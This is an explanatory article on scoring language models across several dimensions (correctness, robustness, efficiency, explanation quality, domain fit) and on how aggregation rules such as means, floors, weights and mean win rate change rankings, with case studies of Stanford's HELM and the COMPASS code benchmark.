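# Scoring language models on several dimensions in technical fields: what to measure and how to combine the scores

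## What one accuracy score leaves out

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, such as an answer to a question, a proof or a piece of code. Researchers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a typical programming benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each taken from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code to resolve the issue, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded.

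Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of tasks. If s_i is 1 when the model gets task i right and 0 when it does not, then over N tasks

accuracy = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

A model that resolves 300 of the 500 issues has an accuracy of 60%. This figure has some value because it is easy to compute and compare. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which looks at leaderboards in medicine, values them for quickly comparing many models under one framework, but advises against choosing a model by leaderboard alone.

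Accuracy can also mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates the two. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of it, so two models can differ reliably on the benchmark but not on the population. Someone choosing a model for work nearly always wants to know accuracy on the wider population. For the model with 60% on 500 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about four points either way, so a lead of one or two points on a leaderboard may be very weak evidence of a lead on similar questions.

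Even a precise accuracy score can mislead. If 10 out of 1,000 welds have cracks, a model that labels every weld "sound" is 99% accurate but finds no cracks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same warning about a safety task in which 1% of the cases are positive. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that accuracy also counts all failures equally, whether a model gives an answer in the wrong format or deletes a production database. The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, add that two models with identical accuracy can fail in very different ways. An engineer can route tasks to a person if a model fails on the same ones every time, but not if the failures change from run to run.

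### Five dimensions and their metrics

A dimension is a quality to be assessed, and a metric is the formula or procedure that turns it into a number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the number suits the purpose. There is no agreed list of dimensions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses eight, including fairness and human oversight. For someone choosing a model for technical work, correctness, robustness, efficiency, explanation quality and domain fit cover much of what matters.

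Correctness is whether the answer is true or does what the task requires. Its usual metric is accuracy. A sorting function, for example, counts as correct if it returns the right order on every test list. Accuracy also depends on how the answers are scored. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two scoring rules for twelve models on the same 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Strict scoring credits only what a program can extract from the answer in the expected format. The other rule uses a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 10th under strict scoring and 1st under the judge, while LLaMA-3.3-70B went from 3rd to 10th. The judge makes mistakes too, so neither ranking is the true one. Strict scoring suits a company that will feed the answers straight into other software. Automatic tests of code can also reject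 a solution that works, because programmers wrote many of them to check one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains.

Robustness is whether a model's answers stay correct when a question changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a model should calculate the same pressure drop whether a pipe's diameter is given as 50 millimetres or 0.05 metres. Evaluators call such a change a perturbation, and a natural metric is the share of correct answers that stay correct after it. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports this share for twelve models, counting only the questions that a model answers correctly under every variant. On average, the models kept 60% of their original accuracy when the researchers shuffled the answer options and 40% when they varied the prompt format. With average losses, a model with a headline accuracy of 80% would fall to 48%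 under shuffled options and 32% under varied formats.

Efficiency is how much money, time or energy a model uses to produce an answer. It can be measured in dollars or seconds per task. If two models write the same working parser, one in 4 seconds and the other in 90, their accuracy scores do not show the difference. Such differences can be very large. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the energy that graphics processors used while running 86 freely downloadable models on seven benchmarks. On one machine, Granite-4.2-30b, set to write out its reasoning first, scored 77.6 and used an average of 1,307 watt-hours per benchmark run. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, without such reasoning, scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours. Simpler substitutes for measuring energy do not work very well. For example, ranking models by the amount of text they generate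 put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order of energy use.

Explanation quality is whether the reasons a model gives are sound and let a reader check the answer. Suppose a pump is cavitating (vapour bubbles are forming in it), and an engineer marks three facts as the explanation: low suction pressure, hot water and a long inlet pipe. The model names the first two and adds the make of the motor, which is irrelevant. Two of the three facts it named are relevant, so its precision (P) is 2/3. It named two of the engineer's three facts, so its recall (R) is also 2/3. A common metric that combines them, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), gives 0.67. In *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) class comparisons between a model's reasons and a human's as tests of plausibility. They criticise such tests for usually overlooking faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons actually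 produced the answer. A model that guesses correctly and then gives a textbook justification can therefore score well.

The last of the five, domain fit, is whether an answer meets the working standards of the field. A patch that passes all its tests but ignores the project's conventions is correct but a poor fit. One metric is the share of outputs that practitioners would accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the approval rates to make 68% count as 100%. A raw rate of 34% therefore counts as 50%.

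On that adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, which a human contributor normally gets, and the newest model in the sample dates from late 2025. The result is still strong evidence that passing tests and being useful are separate dimensions.

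### One scorecard, three winners

Suppose that an engineering firm has scored three invented models on all five dimensions, from 0 to 100, with higher always better.

| Model | Correctness | Robustness | Efficiency | Explanation quality | Domain fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 78 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 72 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 95 | 50 | 80 |

To name a winner, the firm needs an aggregation rule, which turns several scores into one score or ranking. The arithmetic mean adds the five scores and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root. A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 100%. A floor is a minimum score on one dimension that high scores on other dimensions can't offset. The weights below are in the same order as the columns above.

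| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 92 | 80 | 85 | A |
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 75 | 76 | C |
| Geometric mean | 67.3 | 74.9 | 74.3 | B |
| Floor of 60 on every dimension | fails | passes | fails | B |
| Weights 40/10/10/30/10 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 | A |
| Weights 40/10/10/10/30 | 78.2 | 75.9 | 79.5 | C |

Model A leads on correctness and explanation quality, B on robustness, and C on efficiency and domain fit, so no model beats another on every dimension. All three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model matches or beats on every dimension while beating them on at least one. Since the scores are the same throughout, the winner depends on the rule used to combine them, and each rule carries assumptions that the firm may not share. This also applies to rules that consider only which model scores higher and not by how much, such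 as mean win rate and the voting rules.

### May strength offset weakness?

Economists face this problem when they rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) compares a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to a country with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although conditions in them are very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

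The arithmetic mean gives every point the same weight, so ten more points on either efficiency or explanation quality would raise model A's mean by 2. Under the geometric mean, a gain counts relative to the starting score, so raising efficiency from 40 to 50 would add about 3.1 points, while raising explanation quality from 80 to 90 would add about 1.6. This is why C, which scores 50 for explanations, leads under the arithmetic mean but falls behind the more even B under the geometric mean. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) computes both means and treats a large gap between them as a sign that a good average depends on other metrics making up for a weak one.

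With a geometric mean, high scores can still partly offset a low one, but less and less as the low score falls. A score close to zero pulls the combined score down sharply. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) deliberately uses this property to score how well models understand air-traffic instructions. Each element of an instruction, such as the callsign, runway or altitude, counts as 1 if the model gets it and 0 otherwise, and the formula adds a constant of 0.00001 so that the logarithm is defined. With three equally weighted elements, a model that misses one would score about 0.02 instead of the 0.67 an arithmetic mean would give, which is a reasonable penalty if the missing element is the runway.

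A floor, or minimum score, explicitly prevents good results on other measures from offsetting a poor one. Raza and colleagues apply a similar rule to AI systems that take actions. If their measure of unsafe actions reaches 20%, the system gets the lowest possible safety grade, whatever its other safety results. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) suggests a milder use of a floor. The most accurate model in that test had no statistically significant lead, so a company could require adequate accuracy and then choose on metrics where the differences were large and reliable.

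The weakness of a floor is that a small difference in a score, or in the floor itself, can decide whether a model passes. Any floor above 50 and up to 70 leaves only B. A floor of exactly 50 also admits C, which wins if the firm then takes the arithmetic mean. No model passes a floor above 70. If the firm sets the floor at 60, it should therefore be able to say what goes wrong in its work at a score of 59 that does not go wrong at 60, and for many metrics there will be no good answer.

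The choice of mean does not always matter this much. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark suite for long documents, combines three category scores by the harmonic mean (three divided by the sum of the reciprocals), which lowers the combined score even more when one category is weak. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54, though the paper misprints the latter as 50.6. Yet across 26 models, switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places, probably because models good at one kind of long-document task tend to be good at the others. In the invented scorecard, strength on one measure comes with weakness on another. Real scorecards look more like it once they include efficiency, since Yang and Armour found that the highest scores took much more energy.

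### Who sets the weights?

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much of a gain on one dimension makes up for a loss on another. If correctness has a weight of 40% and robustness 10%, a one-point gain in correctness offsets a four-point loss in robustness. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and notes that people tend to read them as statements of importance, although they work as trade-offs in the formula. On the scorecard, a firm that puts 30% on explanation quality gets model A. If it puts 30% on domain fit and 10% on explanation quality instead, it gets model C. The first weighting might well suit a firm whose engineers sign off every calculation, and the second a firm that needs drawings in the client's house format.

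Choosing equal weights is also a judgement. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them because its authors had no evidence that any dimension mattered more than another, so it presents the totals only as descriptive summaries. But equal weights on metrics can still give unequal weights on dimensions. If the firm averaged four correctness metrics with one robustness metric, it would, without anyone having decided to, give correctness 80% of the weight.

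The choice of weights matters more in some cases than in others. In the OECD handbook's worked example, an index of technological achievement, Korea ranks fifth under equal weights and second under weights that experts produced by comparing the indicators in pairs. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, changing the weights of the critical elements by 20% in either direction left the order of the models stable. It makes sense to try several sets of weights, but a firm that has already seen the results can pick the set that favours the model it wanted. Raza and colleagues therefore require evaluators to declare and justify any weights before scoring, and they offer no default set.

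### Units and hidden weights

Accuracy is measured as a percentage, cost in dollars and delay in seconds, so the evaluator has to rescale them before adding them up. The choice of rescaling method can decide the result, even if the weights stay the same.

Say that the three models cost $6.00, $2.50 and $0.50 per thousand tasks. The efficiency scores of 40, 75 and 95 follow if free is 100, $10 is 0, and the scale between them is a straight line. But why $10? Somebody chose it. With a different price at the zero point, and all else the same, the arithmetic means become:

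| Price that scores 0 | Efficiency of A, B, C | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40, 75, 95 | 70 | 75 | 76 | C |
| $20 | 70, 87.5, 97.5 | 76 | 77.5 | 76.5 | B |
| $100 | 94, 97.5, 99.5 | 80.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 | A |

Efficiency has a stated weight of one fifth in every row, but the gap in efficiency scores between the cheapest and most expensive models falls from 55 points to 27.5 and then to 5.5. When the gap is that small, the models' differences on the other four dimensions determine the ranking. A dimension's effective weight, meaning how far it moves the ranking, depends on both its stated weight and how widely the models differ on it. In the first row, efficiency can move the mean by 11 points, while correctness, on which the models are within 12 points of each other, can move it by only 2.4.

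The method that the OECD handbook calls min-max avoids the arbitrary $10 by taking the scale from the data, but the ranking can then depend on which models are included. It gives the best observed value 100 and the worst 0, with the rest in proportion. The three models' costs become efficiency scores of 0, 63.6 and 100, and C wins with a mean of 77. If a fourth model is added that costs $50 and is too weak elsewhere to win, the first three efficiency scores become 88.9, 96.0 and 100. A then wins with 79.8, against 79.2 for B and 77 for C, even though nothing about these three models has changed.

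Raza and colleagues avoid that dependence by comparing cost with a budget set in advance and sorting the results into five bands. Costs up to a quarter of the budget fall in the top band. With a budget of $10, B and C would tie on cost although B costs five times as much, and a similar accuracy band starting at 80% would put all three models level on correctness. Bands are easy to read and hide small differences that mean nothing, but they also hide some that matter.

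For quantities with a true zero, such as energy or cost, the geometric mean is another option. Converting every price from dollars to cents changes all the models' geometric means by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Yang and Armour used the geometric mean to average energy across their benchmarks because, in a plain sum, the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench typically made up 25–29% of the total, while a test of following instructions made up 3–5%. In their data, the two methods ranked the models almost identically. They reported energy and benchmark scores side by side rather than combining them because, they argue, a ratio of score to energy can favour a model that uses very little energy but performs poorly.

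## HELM: seven metrics per task at Stanford, 2022–2026

In November 2022, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a suite that scores language models on much more than accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and first results. Before HELM, developers had mostly picked their own tests. The Stanford team found that the average model had published scores on only 17.9% of what became HELM's main tasks. The original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no data sets in common.

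The team raised that share to 96% by running 30 models from 12 organisations. This took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours. Every model got the same prompts, usually with five solved examples before the question.

The way a prompt presents a question can affect scores more than the choice of model. Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, when each answer option had its own prompt without solved examples, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the options shared one prompt after five solved examples. Giving every model the same prompts removes this source of variation, but the prompts may suit some models better than others. T0++, for instance, got five examples although its developers had designed it to work with none.

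### A grid of scenarios and metrics

Most earlier benchmarks tied a data set to one metric, usually accuracy. HELM defines scenarios and metrics separately, and the team applied each metric to every scenario where it made sense. A scenario is a use of a language model, defined by a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about English Wikipedia articles.

The 16 core scenarios and seven metrics form a grid of 112 cells, of which the team filled 98. In most of the other cells, the metric had no clear meaning for the scenario. For example, a model that only picks an option from a list writes no text that could be toxic. Another 26 scenarios, for a total of 42, tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and the reproduction of copyrighted text.

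Liang and colleagues call the seven items metrics, although each is really a dimension for which they chose one or more formulas.

| Dimension | What HELM measured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers, or the usual equivalent for the task, such as word overlap with a reference answer |
| Calibration | Gap between the model's probabilities and how often it is right |
| Robustness | Worst accuracy across versions of a question with typos and similar changes |
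| Fairness | Worst accuracy across versions in another dialect, or with a different race or gender |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's text mentions social groups or links them to stereotypes |
| Toxicity | Share of the model's texts that an automatic classifier flags as toxic |
| Efficiency | Running time, and the energy and carbon emissions of training |

To make this list, the researchers collected 32 qualities that AI conferences treat as research topics. They kept those they could measure from a model's inputs and outputs, without knowing how its developer had built it or where a customer would use it. They dropped explainability because they thought measuring it requires a model with a particular structure, and maintainability because it depends on the wider system.

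That rule is sensible for comparing 30 very different models, but it favors metrics that are easy to measure from outside the model. HELM doesn't score explanation quality or domain fit, which an engineering firm may care about far more than toxicity. Its medical offshoot, MedHELM, later turned to clinicians' criteria.

### Calibration, robustness and running time

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7, about 700 should be correct. HELM took these probabilities directly from the model's output rather than asking the model to put its confidence into words. The researchers sorted the answers by probability, split them into ten groups of equal size and compared each group's average probability with its share of right answers. With n answers in total and n_b of them in group b,

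calibration error = sum over all groups of (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − average probability in b|

Liang and colleagues illustrate calibration error, for which a perfect score is 0, with eight answers in two groups of four. In the first group, the model's probabilities are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.15, but half the answers are right, so the gap is 0.35. In the second, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.85, and three of the four answers are right (0.75), so the gap is 0.10. The groups are the same size, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.225.

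A low calibration error does not by itself make a model's probabilities useful. If a model assigns 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right, its error is 0, but an engineer can't tell which answers to check. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest probabilities. Many models separated easy questions from hard ones well even though their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

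To measure robustness, the team altered questions with changes such as missing capitals, common misspellings, contractions and synonyms. For example, one econometrics question asks for the optimal forecast of a series, and the altered version changes "optimal" to "best" and "forecast" to "forcast". The metric takes the model's worst result across the versions of a question rather than the average, so a model that gets any version wrong receives no credit for that question. The fairness metric works in the same way, but with changes of dialect, race or gender.

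A model could pass such a test by ignoring small changes, so for two scenarios the team also used questions in which a small edit does change the right answer. GLM-130B was one of the best models on the original film reviews, but its accuracy fell by more than 8% on the edited ones.

Running time is difficult to compare because providers use different hardware and sometimes make requests wait in a queue. HELM estimates it in two parts:

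time = F(length of prompt) + g × (length of answer)

Here F is the time the model needs to process a prompt of a given length, g is the time for each further token (a word or piece of a word), and the prompt and answer lengths are in tokens. If the prompt takes 0.3 seconds and each further token takes 0.05 seconds, a 40-token answer takes 2.3 seconds.

The team reported runtime in two forms. The "denoised" runtime is the time on the provider's own hardware and software without delays from other traffic, so it is roughly the best a customer can expect. The "idealized" runtime is the time on the same hardware and software for every model. It compares the models themselves more fairly, but the researchers could calculate it only for models whose architecture was public.

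### What the seven scores showed

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated in all the scenarios, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. Liang and colleagues attribute the correlation partly to their choice of metrics. This is plausible because the robustness and fairness tests reuse the accuracy questions with small changes. There were still large exceptions. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model at 72.6%, but it fell to 38.9% when the questions were changed.

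Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on OpenBookQA, which consists of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag. Both correlations were above 0.8 in magnitude, although the researchers class both scenarios as tests of common sense. Across the core scenarios, text-davinci-002 came 16th of the 24 models with a calibration score, while the much smaller ada, third from last on accuracy, came seventh.

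The bias and toxicity metrics also ranked the models differently. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three with the least gender bias. Models with better fairness scores tended to mention men and women less evenly. In a separate test of social bias, the only three models with accuracy above 40% were also the only three whose errors on ambiguous questions leaned towards common stereotypes. Three models is a small sample, but one of them, text-davinci-002, had by far the highest accuracy at 89.5%, so ranking by accuracy alone would have put a model with this flaw first.

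The expected trade-off between accuracy and efficiency was weak across the 30 models. Within a family of models, larger versions were more accurate but slower, yet some models were both slower and less accurate than a model from another family. In each scenario, only some of the models were on the Pareto frontier. Running times depended heavily on the length of each scenario's inputs and outputs, which may have obscured part of the trade-off. Yang and Armour's energy measurements suggest that the trade-off is stronger now that models can write out long reasoning before answering.

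### Mean win rate

HELM's first release had no overall score. The team ranked the models separately on six of the seven dimensions, by how often each model beat another across the scenarios. It left out efficiency because comparing models on speed alone means little when a fast model can still be useless.

This aggregation rule is the mean win rate. With M models and S scenarios, the mean win rate of model i is

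W_i = (1/S) × sum over scenarios of (number of other models that i beats in the scenario) / (M − 1)

The mean win rate ranges from 0 for a model that comes last in every scenario to 1 for a model that comes first in every scenario. Ignoring ties, a model with a mean win rate of 0.5 is as likely to win as to lose against a random other model in a random scenario.

*HELM Lite* introduced a smaller version of the suite in December 2023. Liang, Mai and colleagues preferred win rates to average scores because its scenarios used different metrics, such as exact matches for multiple-choice questions and word overlap for translations, and they thought it dubious to average such numbers. Which model wins on a metric doesn't depend on the metric's unit or zero point, so measuring cost in dollars or cents gives the same result.

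They also note that a mean win rate can't be interpreted on its own, because it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

The scorecard of models A, B and C shows how much this can matter when its five dimensions are treated as scenarios. Model A beats both rivals on correctness and explanation quality, beats one on domain fit, and loses to both on robustness and efficiency, so it wins five of its ten comparisons, a win rate of 0.50. C wins six and B wins four.

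Now suppose the firm adds a model D, which scores 88 for correctness, 50 for robustness, 30 for efficiency, 65 for explanation quality and 60 for domain fit. D is worse than A on every dimension, so the firm has no reason to buy it.

| Model | Mean win rate without D | Mean win rate with D | Arithmetic mean of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 76 |
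| D | – | 0.20 | 58.6 |

A beats D on all five metrics, but C beats D on only three, because D scores higher on correctness and explanation quality. A now leads with ten wins out of 15, against nine for C, even though the scores of A, B and C have not changed. Voting theorists have long studied such reversals. On a leaderboard, they also make manipulation possible, because a developer could in principle raise its best model's rank by entering a weaker one that loses to it on every metric but beats some rivals on some of them.

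Mean win rate also ignores the size of a win. C beats A by 55 points on efficiency and by 2 points on domain fit, and each counts as one win. If A scored 81 instead of 78 on domain fit, it would overtake C even without model D, by 0.60 to 0.50, although its arithmetic mean would rise only from 70 to 70.6. HELM's toxicity scores were open to the same problem because nearly all of them were close to zero. They would have had very little effect on an average of the seven dimensions, but under mean win rate a tiny difference in toxicity counts as much as a large one in accuracy.

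### What HELM Lite left out

By the end of 2023, the researchers were calling the original suite HELM Classic and describing it as "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite kept some of the original question-answering and mathematics scenarios and added others in medicine, law and translation. It ranked models by mean win rate on accuracy alone and ran each scenario once instead of three times.

Liang and colleagues removed the robustness and fairness tests because results on these tests, "at least the simple ones" from HELM Classic, correlated well with accuracy. They dropped calibration because outside users could not get probabilities from many newer models. They left safety to a separate benchmark they were developing with the industry consortium MLCommons.

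Accuracy scores in HELM Lite depended on following the required answer format as well as on knowledge. GPT-4 came first overall, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse because it followed the format less well. Yet GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Yi-34B led on questions about stories, and Palmyra X V3 led on translation. The researchers defend the strict scoring by arguing that format matters if another program will read the answer. A hospital whose doctors will read the answers would have good reason to look at the MedQA scores instead of the overall rank.

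### Does correlation make a dimension redundant?

Dropping robustness and fairness was reasonable for a general ranking. If models rank in nearly the same order on robustness as on accuracy, including robustness will change few positions, and every perturbed version of a question requires another model run. The case for dropping them is much weaker for someone choosing a model for a particular job.

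A correlation between two metrics does not show how high the models score on either. If every model lost half its accuracy when questions contained typos, the correlation between accuracy and robustness would be 1, but a model with 90% accuracy would get only 45% on questions with typos. A firm that has set a minimum robustness score needs to know the 45% figure.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. HELM's 2022 list ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and very small models tend to do badly at most things. A buyer usually compares only a few of the best models. The three on the firm's scorecard rank A, C, B on correctness and B, C, A on robustness, and the correlation between the two scores is almost −1. If we add three weak models that score 40, 50 and 60 on correctness and 30, 38 and 47 on robustness, the correlation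 across all six is 0.88.

In HELM's test of detecting toxic comments, OPT-175B had almost the same accuracy on comments that mention Black people (51.3%) and on those that mention White people (50.8%), both close to chance. After perturbations, its accuracy fell to 8.8% on the first group and 24.3% on the second, a gap that the original accuracy scores did not show.

The correlation was with only one, fairly gentle kind of robustness test. Liang and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, which would have taken too many queries, or broad shifts in the type of text. Their robustness score also left out changes to the prompt format, although a separate analysis in the HELM paper found that all the models were sensitive to them. Such changes caused large losses in *There Is No Neutral Harness*. Tests with typos and changed capitals may well add little to an accuracy ranking, but that doesn't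 show that robustness tests in general add little.

HELM Lite dropped calibration because providers withheld the data needed to measure it, not because it was redundant. Calibration was among the dropped dimensions that accuracy predicted worst. An evaluator can still ask a model to state its confidence in words, but that is a different metric and needs its own test. A firm that sends doubtful answers to a human engineer should run such a test, since leaderboards without calibration scores can't help it decide which answers to send.

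Instead of dropping a dimension, an evaluator could test it less. For robustness, this could mean perturbing a random tenth of the questions, or repeating the full test once a year to see whether the correlation still holds for new models. In June 2025, Stanford CRFM added a way to evaluate models with fewer questions. It estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 models, and HELM can use these estimates to pick the questions that are most informative about a new model.

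CRFM has also kept a separate leaderboard for very long documents, *HELM Long Context* (September 2025), although its ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with CRFM's general ranking of the same models. Two of its results would still matter to anyone who needs a model for long documents: Amazon's Nova Lite did better than the larger Nova Pro, and the best score on one retrieval task was only 0.256.

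### The return to a mean score

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM replaced mean win rate with a plain average. Its new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, covered 22 models and five scenarios: general knowledge, graduate-level science questions, following instructions, dialogue and competition mathematics. CRFM said it made the change because mean win rate depends on which models are included and is sensitive to small differences in score that reverse the order of two models. Both weaknesses appear in the scorecard, the first when model D is added and the second when A gains three points.

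An average requires a common scale. Four of the five scenarios already had scores between 0 and 1. For dialogue, three model judges graded each answer from 1 to 10 against a checklist, and CRFM rescaled the result with (score − 1)/9, so a 7 becomes 0.67. But a 7 for dialogue is not necessarily as good as solving 67% of the mathematics problems. The 2023 objection to averaging unlike metrics still applies, and CRFM in effect judged it the smaller problem.

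*HELM Long Context* tested 11 models on five tasks, with 100 questions per task, and their ranking depends on whether they are ordered by mean score or mean win rate. GPT-4.1 is first under either rule. By mean score, GPT-4.1 mini is second with 0.530 and Llama 4 Maverick is fifth with 0.519. By mean win rate, if a tie counts as no win, Maverick is second with 0.70 and GPT-4.1 mini is joint fourth with 0.64. On one task, GPT-4.1, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.214, 0.215 and 0.216, which is no real difference on 100 questions, but mean win rate gives Maverick a full win over GPT-4.1 and Gemini a full win over both.

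The mean gives tasks more influence when their scores vary more. On the task of summarising a novel, scores range only from 0.110 to 0.176, because the metric, which counts overlap with a reference summary, gives every model a low score. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, scores range from 0.35 to 0.70. Each task has a stated weight of one fifth, but the questions can move the mean by 0.07 and the summaries by only 0.013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the best summaries by this metric but came eighth overall. Mean win rate would have given the two tasks much more equal influence, but it would also have counted very small differences between summaries as wins.

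CRFM's choice of mean score makes sense for a public leaderboard that keeps adding models. Each model's mean stays the same when others are added, so readers can compare this month's table with last month's. The case for mean win rate is stronger for a fixed shortlist with metrics in very different units, provided that very close scores count as ties.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) again uses a mean score to combine seven Arabic-language benchmarks. One of them, AraTrust, tests safety, and the others mostly test knowledge and language. Good exam results could therefore offset an unsafe model's poor AraTrust score. Requiring a minimum AraTrust score would prevent this, and users can apply that requirement themselves because the results include a separate score for each benchmark.

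### A living benchmark in maintenance mode

The 2022 team wanted HELM to be a "living benchmark" that would keep gaining scenarios, metrics and models. That plan ended on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software as their time allows. They still accept code for widely used models and scenarios but add no new features, and the leaderboards get no new evaluations.

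CRFM still issues corrections. Two days after the change, it reported a bug in the first version of HELM Arabic, which had omitted the passage that some questions on two of the benchmarks referred to. The second version fixed this, and some scores changed slightly.

The leaderboards will quickly become less useful for choosing a current model because they will not include models released after May 2026. Users can run the software on a newer model, but the result may not be comparable with those in the old table. Stanford CRFM warns that scenarios may break when outside services change and that providers may withdraw models. Withdrawals can also affect grading, because HELM Capabilities uses GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge dialogue. If one of them becomes unavailable, a different set of judges will grade new models.

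HELM's old results remain useful for studying how to combine scores. Its leaderboards include the models' answers and the exact prompts along with the scores, so researchers can apply a new metric, a minimum score or another aggregation rule without rerunning the models.

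## Program code: correctness, speed and maintainability

A program can return the right answers and still be too slow to use or too tangled to change safely. Code suits scoring on several dimensions because a computer can run a program on test cases, time it, and inspect how it is written. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) did all three, using 50 problems from public contests that the testing company Codility held between 2011 and 2021.

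COMPASS measures efficiency by how fast the finished program runs, whereas Yang and Armour, like HELM, measured the time or energy a model needs to write its answer.

The Codility team tested OpenAI's o4-mini-high, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 64 Python programs per problem, or 3,200 programs per model and 9,600 in all. Newer models have superseded all three, so the results are now useful mainly for understanding the dimensions.

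The team also compared a neutral prompt with prompts that stressed passing every test, speed on large inputs, or both. The choice of prompt made little difference. Asking for speed raised the average efficiency score from 71.0 to 72.4, and even for Claude, the slowest of the three, only from 33.8 to 37.2. None of the prompts asked for readable code, so the quality scores reflect each model's default style.

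### How COMPASS scores a program

The correctness score is the percentage of ordinary tests that a program passes, including tests of unusual inputs. A program that passes nine of ten tests scores 90, whereas most coding benchmarks would count it as a failure.

The efficiency score is the percentage of tests passed in a separate set whose inputs are close to the largest size the problem allows. Each test has a strict time limit derived from an expert's solution. Large inputs matter because a slow method can still finish quickly on small ones. Suppose one program needs about n³ steps for a list of n items and another needs about n log n. With 10 items, they take about 1,000 and 33 steps, and both finish almost instantly. With 100,000 items, they take about a million billion and 1.7 million steps.

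The team measured quality with CodeScene, a commercial tool for static analysis, which means inspecting code without running it. CodeScene checks such things as function length, duplicated code, naming and nesting (conditions and loops placed inside one another). One of its measures, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function, usually as one plus the number of decision points. A function with three "if" statements and one loop scores 5. CodeScene combines its findings into a grade from 1 to 10, which the team rescaled to a maximum of 100.

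The composite score is the plain average of the three.

| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 95.6 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 92.3 | 66.1 |

(The published composites are 0.3 to 0.5 points below the average of the three means, for reasons the paper does not give.)

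Claude's median program passed all the correctness tests but only 22% of the large-input tests. On a problem called flooded_island, all three models passed every correctness test in all 64 attempts, so a benchmark that checked only correctness would have given them the same score. For efficiency, Claude scored 0.8 and the other two scored 100.

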